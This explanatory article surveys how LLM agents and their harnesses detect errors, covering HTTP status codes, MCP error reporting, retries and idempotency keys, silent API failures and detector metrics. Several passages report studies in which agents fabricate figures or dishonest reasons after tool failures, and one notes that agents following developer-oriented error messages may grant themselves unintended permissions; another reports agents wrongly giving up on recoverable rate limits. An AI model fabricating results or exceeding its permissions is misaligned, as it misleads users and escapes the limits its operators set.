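# How LLM agents detect their own errors: status codes, output validation, self-critique and separate critic models

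## What counts as an error, and how can an agent detect one?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, usually calls to software tools, and reading the results. Agents repair code, operate websites, analyse data and answer customers' requests. Error detection is how the agent, or the software around it, recognises that an action has gone wrong. It matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent builds each action on the results of earlier ones, and some of its actions, such as payments, change things outside the conversation.

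### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The order contains the kettle, at $34, and a toaster, at $52. The model first requests a lookup of order 4471. It cannot run anything itself, so ordinary software makes the call and adds the order record to the text the model reads next. The model then requests a refund of $34, the software makes that call too, and the payment system returns a success code. Finally, the model writes to the customer that the money is on its way. The ordered record of reasoning, actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

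The software around the model is called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: the agent loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters the model's context, and some control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as a spending limit or a check in ordinary code. So some error detection happens in the model, and some happens in the harness, independently of the model.

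*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as picking an action *a*ₜ at step *t* according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) contains every observation and action so far. If the lookup returns another customer's order, that record stays in the context and can influence every later action.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often agents make an error after a correct step and after a wrong one. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use, which here means work in a terminal. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that increase probably reflects hard tasks, on which both steps would have gone wrong anyway. Even at a constant 5.3% per step, only about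 one in six computer-use runs of average length, 33 steps, would contain no errors.

### Errors and failed tasks

An agent can make an error and still complete its task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows a standard 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing, which defines an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from the service the system should deliver. Suppose the shop's agent plans to refund the whole $86 order when the request is for $34. That plan is an error, but the task still succeeds if the agent rereads the request and corrects the sum before it calls the payment tool.

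Rahman and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a step is wrong only if the agent makes a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time. The two definitions give different answers when a tool supplies bad data. If the lookup returns an outdated price of $30 instead of $34 and the agent refunds $30, the agent has made no mistake in the narrow sense, though the state of the system is wrong. The wider definition is more useful for detection, since the customer is $4 short whether or not the agent was at fault.

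A task can also fail without any identifiable wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each run to look for an action after which the correct remaining actions could no longer reach the goal. They found such an action in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, often by transferring the customer to a human. A detector that checks each action for mistakes could pass every step of such a run.

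### Noticing, locating, deciding and recovering

Suppose the $86 refund has gone out. First, someone or something has to notice that the result is wrong. The next step is to locate the fault, which could lie in the order record, the agent's reading of the request or the payment call. The third is to decide whether to retry, reverse the payment, ask a person or carry on. The last step, recovery, is getting the shop's $52 back.

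A model can often tell that a run failed without finding the step where it first went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to judge finished runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the failed software-engineering runs but named the exact step of the first mistake in only 21.9% of them. This gap matters for any system that undoes work. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that names the faulty step so that the agent can return to the state before it and retry from there. If the detector names a step that is too late, the rollback leaves the error in place, and if it names one that is too early, the agent discards good work.

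Noticing an error is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error traces steered them back. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as directional because it rests on smaller samples. In Duan and colleagues' data, 172 of the 725 errors that agents resolved without help disappeared with no visible sign that the agent had recognised them. For example, an agent stuck switching between two product pages may pick the right product and move on.

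That last result complicates the decision stage, which Duan and colleagues model as a choice between waiting and intervening. Waiting is sometimes right even when the warning is correct.

Recovery rates can't always be compared across studies, because researchers define "recovery" differently. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the agent fixes that local problem, which happened for 54.8% of errors in their desktop tasks. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the agent goes on to solve the whole task, which happened in 30.5% of runs with a first mistake.

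### Three sources of evidence

Evidence of an error can come from a tool's error signal, a programmed check on the content of a result, or a model's judgement.

An error signal is a timeout, an exception or a message such as "not found". It arrives with the result and costs practically nothing to read. One of Naagarajan and Streif's retail agents requested an exchange for order #W0000000, a placeholder that it had never looked up, and the tool returned an error because no such order existed. Had the invented number belonged to a real order, that error would not have appeared. The signal covers whether the call ran, and says little about whether it was the right call. A refund of $86 is a perfectly valid request, so the payment system returns a success code. (A call that returns success with a wrong, partial or irrelevant result is a silent failure.)

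A programmed check compares the result with a rule. The shop's harness could require that the order belong to the customer who is writing, and that the refund not exceed the price of the damaged item. A looser rule that caps refunds at the order total would allow the $86 refund. Programmed checks run quickly and produce the same outcome every time, but it takes work to write them and to obtain trustworthy data to compare against.

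A good rule can also fail when the data is bad. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents and used code to test whether the figures in a final answer appeared in, or followed from, the tool outputs. When a tool returned only some of a table's rows, the agent's answer agreed with those rows, and most of these wrong answers passed the test.

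A model's judgement is the most flexible source. The model that did the work, or a separate critic, reads the trajectory and decides whether it makes sense. It can compare the $86 with the customer's words and conclude that the customer wanted a refund for the kettle alone, even if nobody wrote a rule for that case. This requires extra model calls. In Kaynar and colleagues' system, the supervising model made 6.4 calls per run on average, while the agent itself took 11 steps.

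A model's judgement is also less dependable than code. An early version of that system asked a model whether the agent had fabricated its final answer. Of the model's 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. A critic that reads only the transcript also cannot check the state of the environment the agent acted on. Naagarajan and Streif gave τ-bench transcripts to a judge model, which called 99% of the runs failures and ranked them no better than chance. Success on that benchmark depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. A judge with access to the database would have a different and probably easier task.

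For the refund agent, the coverage looks roughly like this:

| What goes wrong | Error signal | Programmed check | Model reading the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup times out | Catches it | Adds nothing | Catches it from the error message |
| The lookup returns another customer's order | Misses it | Catches it if a rule compares the customer's identity | May catch it if the record includes a name |
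| The agent refunds $86 instead of $34 | Misses it | Catches it if a rule caps the refund at the item's price | May catch it, since the request and the sum are both in the text |
| The payment system returns success but sends no money | Misses it | Catches it if the check queries the payment record afterwards | Misses it |

Most research on these methods is recent. *ReAct* (2022) interleaved a model's reasoning with its actions and their results. In 2023, *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues, had agents write down lessons from failed attempts. The same year, *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, had a model criticise and revise its own output, and *CRITIC*, by Gou and colleagues, had the model check its output with outside tools. Researchers then turned to fault injection, an old technique from hardware and software testing in which the experimenter introduces a known fault and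 observes the effects. *AgenTracer*, by Zhang and colleagues, applied it to agents in 2025. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), *AgentCheck* (2026), *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) and Kaynar and colleagues' study followed.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of real errors that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors. People often confuse precision with recall, and the difference between them becomes large when errors are rare.

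Suppose agents take 1,000 steps and 5% of them are wrong. A check with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, which sounds respectable, gives these results:

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 |

The check raises 135 flags, of which 40 are correct, so its precision is about 30%. The 5% error rate is plausible. If runs kept to the step-to-step rates that Rahman and colleagues measured, just under 5% of steps would be wrong in software engineering and about 11% in computer use.

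In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share π of wrong steps,

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 10% to about 4%, with recall unchanged, for half of the flags to be right. Whether that reduction is worth the effort depends on what a flag triggers. Ninety-five unnecessary repeat lookups would do the shop little harm, but ninety-five blocked refunds would anger many customers.

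Naagarajan and Streif apply the same formula to whole runs. Their combined detector had 63% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, and its precision was 0.98 on test data in which 87% of runs had failed. Its precision would drop to 0.25 in a deployment where 5% of runs fail, and to 0.06 where 1% fail. Precision measured on a benchmark full of failures is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms an operator will get.

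Many detectors give a score rather than a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a warning. Researchers often summarise such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random failure above a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not change with how common failures are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many warnings will be false in daily use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example from the related problem of spotting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

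A detector can also get a decent AUROC from a trivial signal, such as the number of steps in a run. On Naagarajan and Streif's τ-bench runs, a detector that used the model's internal activations reached 0.787, while one that only counted steps reached 0.716.

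## What can an agent learn from status codes and error messages?

When the refund agent looks up an order or issues a payment, it usually sends the request over HTTP, the protocol behind web pages and most online services. The server's reply includes a three-digit status code. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard that defines what HTTP messages mean, groups these codes by their first digit. Codes starting with 2 mean the server received, understood and accepted the request. Codes starting with 4 mean the problem appears to be with the request, and codes starting with 5 mean the server failed to carry out a request that looked valid. Software that doesn't recognize a code should go by the first digit, so it should treat an unknown 4xx code as a 400.

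| Code | Meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| 202 Accepted | The server has taken the request but hasn't finished it | Check the outcome later |
| 400 Bad Request | The server can't or won't process the request because it looks faulty | Correct the request |
| 401 Unauthorized | The request lacks valid credentials | Supply them, or ask for them |
| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request and refuses it | Stop, or ask a person for permission |
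| 404 Not Found | The server has nothing at that address, or won't reveal that it has | Check the identifier |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client has sent too many requests in a given time | Wait, then resend |
| 500 Internal Server Error | Something unexpected went wrong in the server | Find out whether the action took effect before resending |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or down for maintenance | Wait, then resend |

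The 429 code comes from RFC 6585 (2012). A 429 or 503 reply can include a Retry-After header, which gives either a number of seconds to wait or a date and time.

An agent can easily misread a 202 as success. If the payment system answers the $34 refund request with a 202, it has only queued the refund and, under the HTTP standard, may never carry it out. The agent should check the refund's status before telling the customer that the money is on its way.

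### When to resend and when to change the request

Resending an identical request can help only if something outside the request has changed. After a 503 or a 429, the harness should wait and resend, because overloaded servers recover and rate limits reset. After a 400 or a 404, the agent has to change the request, for example by correcting a mistyped order number. After a 401 or a 403, the agent needs a credential or a permission, which it often can't get without a person's help.

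Status codes don't reliably show whether a fault is temporary. Under RFC 9110, a 404 doesn't indicate whether the resource is missing temporarily or permanently, and a 500 can come from a brief fault or from a bug that will recur on every retry. At least one vendor uses a 400 (Bad Request) for throttling. A harness should therefore limit its retries even when a fault looks temporary.

Matching the response to the fault seems to work better than retrying after every failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that sorts failures into classes and picks a response for each, such as waiting after a timeout or repairing malformed arguments. On a 100-task benchmark with injected faults, it reached 98.8% success, against 94.5% for a harness that only retried. With a single recovery attempt,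 it reached 94.0%, against 85.3% for the retry-only harness. Suresh Babu and Agrawal chose both the faults and the classes, and their tools were simple local programs, so the gap may be smaller with real services, whose faults are harder to classify.

For the waiting itself, most retry code uses exponential backoff with jitter. The maximum wait doubles after each failure, up to a cap, and the actual wait is a random time below that maximum. In one common version, the wait before retry *n*, counting from 0, is

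*w*ₙ = random(0, min(*C*, *b* · 2ⁿ)),

where *b* is the first maximum and *C* is the cap. With *b* = 1 second, *C* = 10 seconds and five retries, the maximum waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 seconds. The harness then waits 12.5 seconds in total on average, and never more than 25.

Doubling the wait gives a struggling server more time to recover before each retry. The randomness spreads out the retries when many clients fail together. Suppose 100 of the shop's agents lose their connection to the order database at the same moment. If they all wait exactly 8 seconds, the database gets 100 requests at once just as it comes back. If each picks a random time within those 8 seconds, it gets about 12 a second. When a server sends a Retry-After header, the harness should wait at least that long and add a random delay.

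### How an error reaches the model

The status code goes to the software that made the call, and the model sees only what that software passes on. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server wraps a service, such as the shop's payment system, and offers it to agents as a set of tools. If the payment system returns a 403, the server's code determines how much of that response reaches the agent.

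The MCP specification provides two ways to report a failure. A protocol error replaces the result and covers problems with the call itself, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the field isError set to true and a text explaining the problem, such as "refund exceeds the price of the item". Under the November 2025 version, servers should report invalid arguments as execution errors, because a model that reads the explanation can correct its call. The specification also recommends that the agent's software pass execution errors to the model, but makes passing on protocol errors optional.

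The harness can check the isError field with ordinary code, without interpreting the error message, and then retry, count the failure or stop the run. The model can use the message to choose a better call. If a wrapper returns an error as plain text without the field, the model may still notice the problem, but the harness has nothing reliable to check.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had this problem in its own agent software, though outside MCP. *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis*, a report in GitLab's issue tracker, describes an agent that tried to open a merge request, a proposal to add code to a project. The server rejected the request with a 403. The tool caught the resulting exception and returned a line of text that contained the word "error" and the code 403. The harness detected a failure only if an exception escaped from the tool or the returned text contained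 one of five phrases, such as "tool exception occurred due to". Neither happened, so the harness logged a success, sent a success event to the user interface and moved on to the next step, although no merge request existed.

Several other tools, including those that create branches and update merge requests, handled errors the same way. GitLab proposes auditing every tool and fixing the ones that hide errors. This is sounder than adding a sixth phrase to the list, because the next tool's errors may use different wording again.

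The wording of an error message also affects what the model does next. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which coding agents repaired fewer type errors when the messages contained less detail. But detail written for the wrong reader can mislead. The paper examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers, including 209 messages about credentials, permissions or rate limits, and reports that messages written for developers did the most harm to the most capable agents. One plausible reason is that capable models follow instructions in tool output more reliably. A message such as "create a key with write access and try again" is good advice for the developer who owns the account, but an agent that follows it may be giving itself permissions that nobody meant it to have.

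### When a payment times out

Suppose the harness sends the $34 refund request and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The payment system may never have received the request, may have paid but had its reply lost, or may still be processing the payment. The shop can't tell which. If the harness resends the request and the first one did go through, the customer gets $68, and even a cap at the $86 order total wouldn't prevent that. If it doesn't resend, the customer may get nothing. A 500 error can leave the same doubt, because a server can fail after it has moved the money.

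A request is idempotent if sending it several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. Looking up an order and setting its status to "refunded" are idempotent, but paying $34 isn't. RFC 9110 advises clients not to resend a non-idempotent request automatically unless they know that a repeat is harmless or that the first attempt never took effect.

Before retrying, the harness can try to find out whether the first attempt went through by listing the refunds on order 4471, and resend only if the $34 is missing. Alternatively, it can make a retry harmless by attaching the same idempotency key, a unique label for this refund, to the first attempt and every retry. A service that supports these keys stores the result under the key and answers a repeat with the stored result instead of paying again.

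*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested both methods in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment, over 25,930 runs with nine models. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, six leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the original request was still in progress, the leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and retried, and then the first request also completed.

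Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. The proof compares a case in which the request never runs with one in which it runs after a delay δ. Until the request runs, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that completes the task in the first case must resend the request at some point, say within a time *T* of the timeout. If δ is longer than *T* plus any lag before new records become visible, the agent has seen the same results in the second case, so it resends there too and the action happens twice.

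Waiting before the check helps only if the delay δ has a known limit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness got 99% of runs right by waiting until 120 seconds after the original request. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting one hour got only 84% right.

Idempotency keys worked much better. Li tested four models on a version of the services that accepted a key for every non-idempotent action. The models attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate for requests still in progress fell from 61% to 9%. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and retries with a new one. It is therefore safer for the harness to create the key and reuse it for retries than to leave this to the model.

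Li also found that automatic retries in the harness, without keys, cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. So the backoff formula is safe for lookups, but for payments it needs a key or firm evidence that the first attempt failed. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check the outcome (13%) than when they did (28% to 31%, depending on how quickly the records updated). They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but when they could, they relied on a reading that couldn't show a request still in progress.

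An agent can be prevented from paying twice and still not know whether the first payment went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested preventing duplicate actions separately from finding out whether an action had happened. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through an experimental harness and injected ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an action, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The full version of the harness logged each action before sending it, used idempotency keys, and queried the target system after a crash to find out what had happened, which is called reconciliation.

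In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials. Xu then switched off reconciliation but kept the log and the keys. The harness still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. In the shop, the customer would get $34 exactly once, but the agent couldn't confirm that the money was on its way.

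That result depends partly on the design of Xu's harness, which marks an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't resend it. Under Li's assumptions, the harness could resolve the ambiguity by resending the action with the same key, because the service would return the original outcome. Reconciliation is needed when the harness can't resend the action or the service doesn't keep the outcome.

In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions duplicated every new alert and ticket update, but didn't duplicate any changes to a case's status. The target accepted a status change only if the case still had the expected earlier status, so it rejected the repeated request. A precondition like this can prevent an action from taking effect twice, even without a key.

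Xu's full harness processed actions at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. When Xu caused writes to the harness's evidence record to fail, the harness left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than marking them complete. The trials used no live model and only 42 distinct actions, and Xu built both the harness and the target system, so the trials are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of the rates to expect in practice.

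### How well do agents handle explicit errors?

Fault-injection studies from 2026 report very different amounts of damage from errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* reports the most damage. It introduces MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can corrupt, delay or replace the tools' replies. To make the mix of faults realistic, the researchers classified reports from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Of the 14,829 failures, 10,393 were explicit errors, and most failures persisted until someone fixed them. The researchers then ran 25 tasks with three agent frameworks and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. With faults injected, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

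When faults occurred, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%). This is weak evidence about model size in general, because both models come from one family and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a considerable difference in either direction.

Most of the fall in scores probably occurred because MCP-Injector, once it selected a permanent fault, applied that fault to every later tool call in the run. The most common choice, with a weight of about two-thirds, was an error message on every call, which left the agent with no working tools. An honest agent could then only report the problem, which earned little credit. One agent that said it couldn't query the map search and offered to try another approach scored 0 on every measure.

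The agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary. In the reasoning they examined from the 120B model, the researchers found no case where it worked out that a fault was permanent. It often guessed that it had formatted the arguments badly, then varied them or tried a related tool. In one run, after repeated access-denied errors, the model wrote "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop." but carried on until it ran out of turns.

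Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report almost the opposite. They tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and injected a fault into 20% of calls. Most models kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. But in the published procedure, the injection software retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls on which a fault gets through is therefore

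0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2%. In a run of ten calls, roughly four agents in five would meet no fault at all. The high scores show that temporary faults do little harm behind a retry loop, and leave open how well the models handle errors that reach them.

In *ReliabilityBench*, faults reached the agent on about 17.5% of calls, but a fault on one call usually didn't carry over to the next. Agents passed 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate limits. The paper concludes that rate limits are the most harmful type, but with 80 runs per type, the difference is four runs, which is too few to support a ranking. Agents that alternated between reasoning and action recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52, but these samples are also small.

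These results are compatible if we account for how long the faults last. Agents recover from most errors that clear by the next attempt, but do badly when a tool they need stays broken. The studies give less support to any general figure for how well agents tolerate errors, because that figure depends largely on which faults the experimenter chooses.

Sachin Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, tested what helps an agent recover. Agents worked in an isolated but real GitLab installation, where they had to read files, create one specified issue, write a report and verify the result. The harness injected 429, 503 and 403 errors, and code checked the final state and the required steps. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 21 of 48 runs with rate limits when the harness waited but didn't resend the request. A single automatic retry raised this to 46. When the server rejected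 the first three writes with a 503, GPT-4o mini failed all 24 runs with or without the retry.

Written advice did less well than the retry. The main comparison had 1,944 planned runs. An agent that tried to finish with steps outstanding could receive either a neutral invitation to take another turn or a message that listed the missing steps and explained what to do. Compared with the neutral message, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some outcomes are missing.

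In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice, the rate limit lasted one or five seconds. The agents still had their tools, but they made no further calls and reported that rate limiting had stopped them. The advice ended with the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." This is appropriate for a 403 but not for a 429 that clears in five seconds. The instruction is the most likely cause of the failures, although the experiment couldn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

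Newer models can have this problem too. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, advice turned 17 successes into failures and no failures into successes across 215 pairs of runs. All 17 involved bursts of server errors. In later tests with a revised recovery policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without advice. The revised advice, which included the harness's record of what had run, still helped GPT-4o mini, increasing the number of runs that reached the correct final state from 72 to 82 out of 96.

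## Why can a call that reports success still have failed?

A server can return a 200 status code and still answer a different question from the one the agent asked. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. The requests differed only in how they expressed the person's seniority and the size of the company. The service answered all four with a 200 and no error message.

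| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no range) | 160,884 |

This service writes the range 51 to 200 as "51,200", so the first request is correct. The second fails because the service's term for a vice president is "vp", and it returns nothing for the synonym. An agent could easily conclude from the empty result that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

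The third request has a hyphen where the service expects a comma, and it returns the same result as the fourth, which has no range. A working filter would do this only if every vice president in the database worked at a company with 51 to 200 employees, and the result of the first request rules that out. The service must have discarded the range. If the first count is right, about 82% of the people in the third result work at companies of the wrong size. This failure is harder to spot than a result of zero, because 160,884 is a believable number.

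### A test for misread filters

Li and colleagues turned this comparison into a test that makes three calls for each parameter. One call leaves the parameter out, one gives it a valid value, and one gives it an altered value, such as a synonym or a different number format. The test then compares the number of results and the identities of the first five.

| What call B returns | Verdict |
|---|---|
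| An error | The failure is explicit |
| The same as A | The service understood the altered value |
| Nothing, although A returned something | Silent empty result |
| The same as C | The service dropped the filter |
| Anything else | The service took the value to mean something else |

The test works only if A and C return different results. If a valid value doesn't change the results, the researchers can't tell whether the service dropped the filter. They excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason, and some of those may be filters that the service always ignores. They also made call C twice, because live data changes. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042.

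Among 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors, the best predictor of an explicit error was how the vendor had stated the rule for a parameter. Some rules appear in the schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's inputs, as a list of permitted values or a numeric limit that software can check. Others appear only in a sentence written for people. Excluding altered values that the service understood, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

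The 111 out of 111 result is weaker evidence than the 44 silent failures. Li and colleagues work for Monid, a company that gives customers access to many vendors' services through one account, and they made all their calls through it. Monid's own software raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor, so the result shows that a validator enforces the rules in its schema, which is nearly true by design. The result also suits Monid, which runs such a validator. The requests behind the 44 silent failures did reach the vendors.

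The researchers also audited 2,501 public API descriptions from outside Monid. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable rule, and 40.1% of the descriptions contained at least one rule that was written in prose but missing from the schema.

Twelve models then tried to use some of these services. One parameter took the name of a department, and its description gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. The models failed to find an accepted term in any of 88 attempts. With the full list in the schema, they found one in all 89 attempts. Most of that improvement probably came from showing the models the accepted terms, rather than from putting them in the schema, since the models missed only 9 times in 178 on two other parameters whose descriptions listed the terms in prose.

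In 94 complete runs, where the agent read the result and answered a user, the run ended with an empty result. The researchers counted a retry as detection. Agents retried in 11 of these runs (12%), and no retry found the data. One agent looking for security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service listed these people under "it". Monid's explicit errors listed the permitted values, so agents that received these errors didn't have to guess.

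The 12% figure probably understates how many agents had doubts, since most final answers contained some hedging. Even so, 41% claimed no such people existed, and 12% gave an invented figure.

### Kinds of silent failure

False empty results and dropped filters both occur when the service misinterprets the request. In other silent failures, the service interprets the request correctly but returns incomplete, outdated or wrong data.

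| Kind | What the agent receives | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing, although matching records exist | A search for "paid" refunds finds none because the system calls them "settled" |
| Dropped filter | The answer to a broader question | A search for one customer's orders returns everyone's |
| Partial | Some of the data, with no sign that the rest is missing | The order record lists the toaster but leaves out the kettle |
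| Stale | Data that used to be correct | The kettle's price is $30, from before it rose to $34 |
| Corrupted | A well-formed but wrong value | The kettle's price comes back as $43 |

A search that wrongly returns no results can undermine precautions against paying twice. If the harness checks for an existing refund after a timeout but uses the wrong search term, it finds nothing and may pay the customer again.

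An agent can also cause a silent failure by making a request less specific than the user's. Li and colleagues tested a car-search service that described a vehicle's condition as "used or new". When a user wanted certified pre-owned cars, the models asked for used cars in all 23 attempts, although the service had an undocumented term for certified ones. The service returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The three-call test can't detect this, because the request was valid and the service answered it correctly.

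Silent faults seem to be common in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

### Where the information gets lost

An agent often reaches a database through two layers, the database's API and a wrapper that presents the API to the agent as a tool. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for silent failures at each layer in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. An AI agent read the documentation, proposed possible failures and ran test queries. Two of the researchers then checked 198 cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The other 14 included limitations of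 the databases themselves, results that the agent misread, and a few cases whose origin the researchers couldn't determine.

In many of the failures, the call returned only part of the data. A search of EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data with more than 61,000 entries, returned at most 1,000 records, which an agent could mistake for the complete set. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, left out the measures of completeness and contamination that the API supplied, so the agent couldn't tell a good genome from a poor one. The agent caused some failures itself. It searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical studies, for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got an empty result.

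The researchers tested cases that already looked suspicious, so the 91 failures in 198 cases can't be read as a general failure rate of 46%. They also defined failure broadly, counting functions that a database offers on its website but not through its API, although an agent that can't call a function hasn't necessarily received a wrong answer. The audit is more useful for showing where to look for failures. Most of the losses it found occurred before the result reached the agent.

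The harness can lose data too. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied their own agent, which diagnoses faults from records of Linux system activity. Its harness cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results before they reached the model. Within the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but a neighbouring list reached it in only 4.7% because it came later in the text. The cuts were unnecessary, since the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the space available to the model.

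In a controlled experiment, cutting the results raised the agent's median number of tool calls from 53 to 68 but didn't make it less accurate. It named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with cut results and 14 of 15 with complete ones. That process was the busiest on the system, so it also appeared near the top of other tables. In a later test with a less conspicuous faulty process, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and 0 of 5 with cut ones. These samples are small, but they suggest that partial results are most harmful when the missing evidence appears nowhere else.

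Stale results often come from the copies of data that companies keep to save time, such as caches, precomputed totals and search indexes. *ChurnBench* (2026) found that results don't become more outdated as a cache gets older if the system refreshes it on a schedule. Staleness depends instead on how long the system waits between refreshes and how quickly the underlying data changes. A cache that the shop set up years ago but refreshes every hour will rarely give the wrong price for a kettle.

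### Which silent failures mislead agents most?

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model unusable tool results and varied whether the tool's status field reported the failure. The model needed a value, such as an account balance, that it could get only from the tool. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the result didn't support or a false reason for declining to answer. When the status was "error", none of the answers were dishonest. When it was "ok", the share of dishonest answers was 45.3% for a redacted value, 23.3% for a corrupted one, 18.6% for a stale one, 8.1% for an empty result and 3.5% for a result cut off before the value. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, so current models may do better.

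Incomplete data was the most harmful of the nine faults that Kaynar and colleagues tested, and 38.3% of runs with it ended with a wrong answer presented as fact. In one run, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. To check that the content of the result was responsible, the researchers kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

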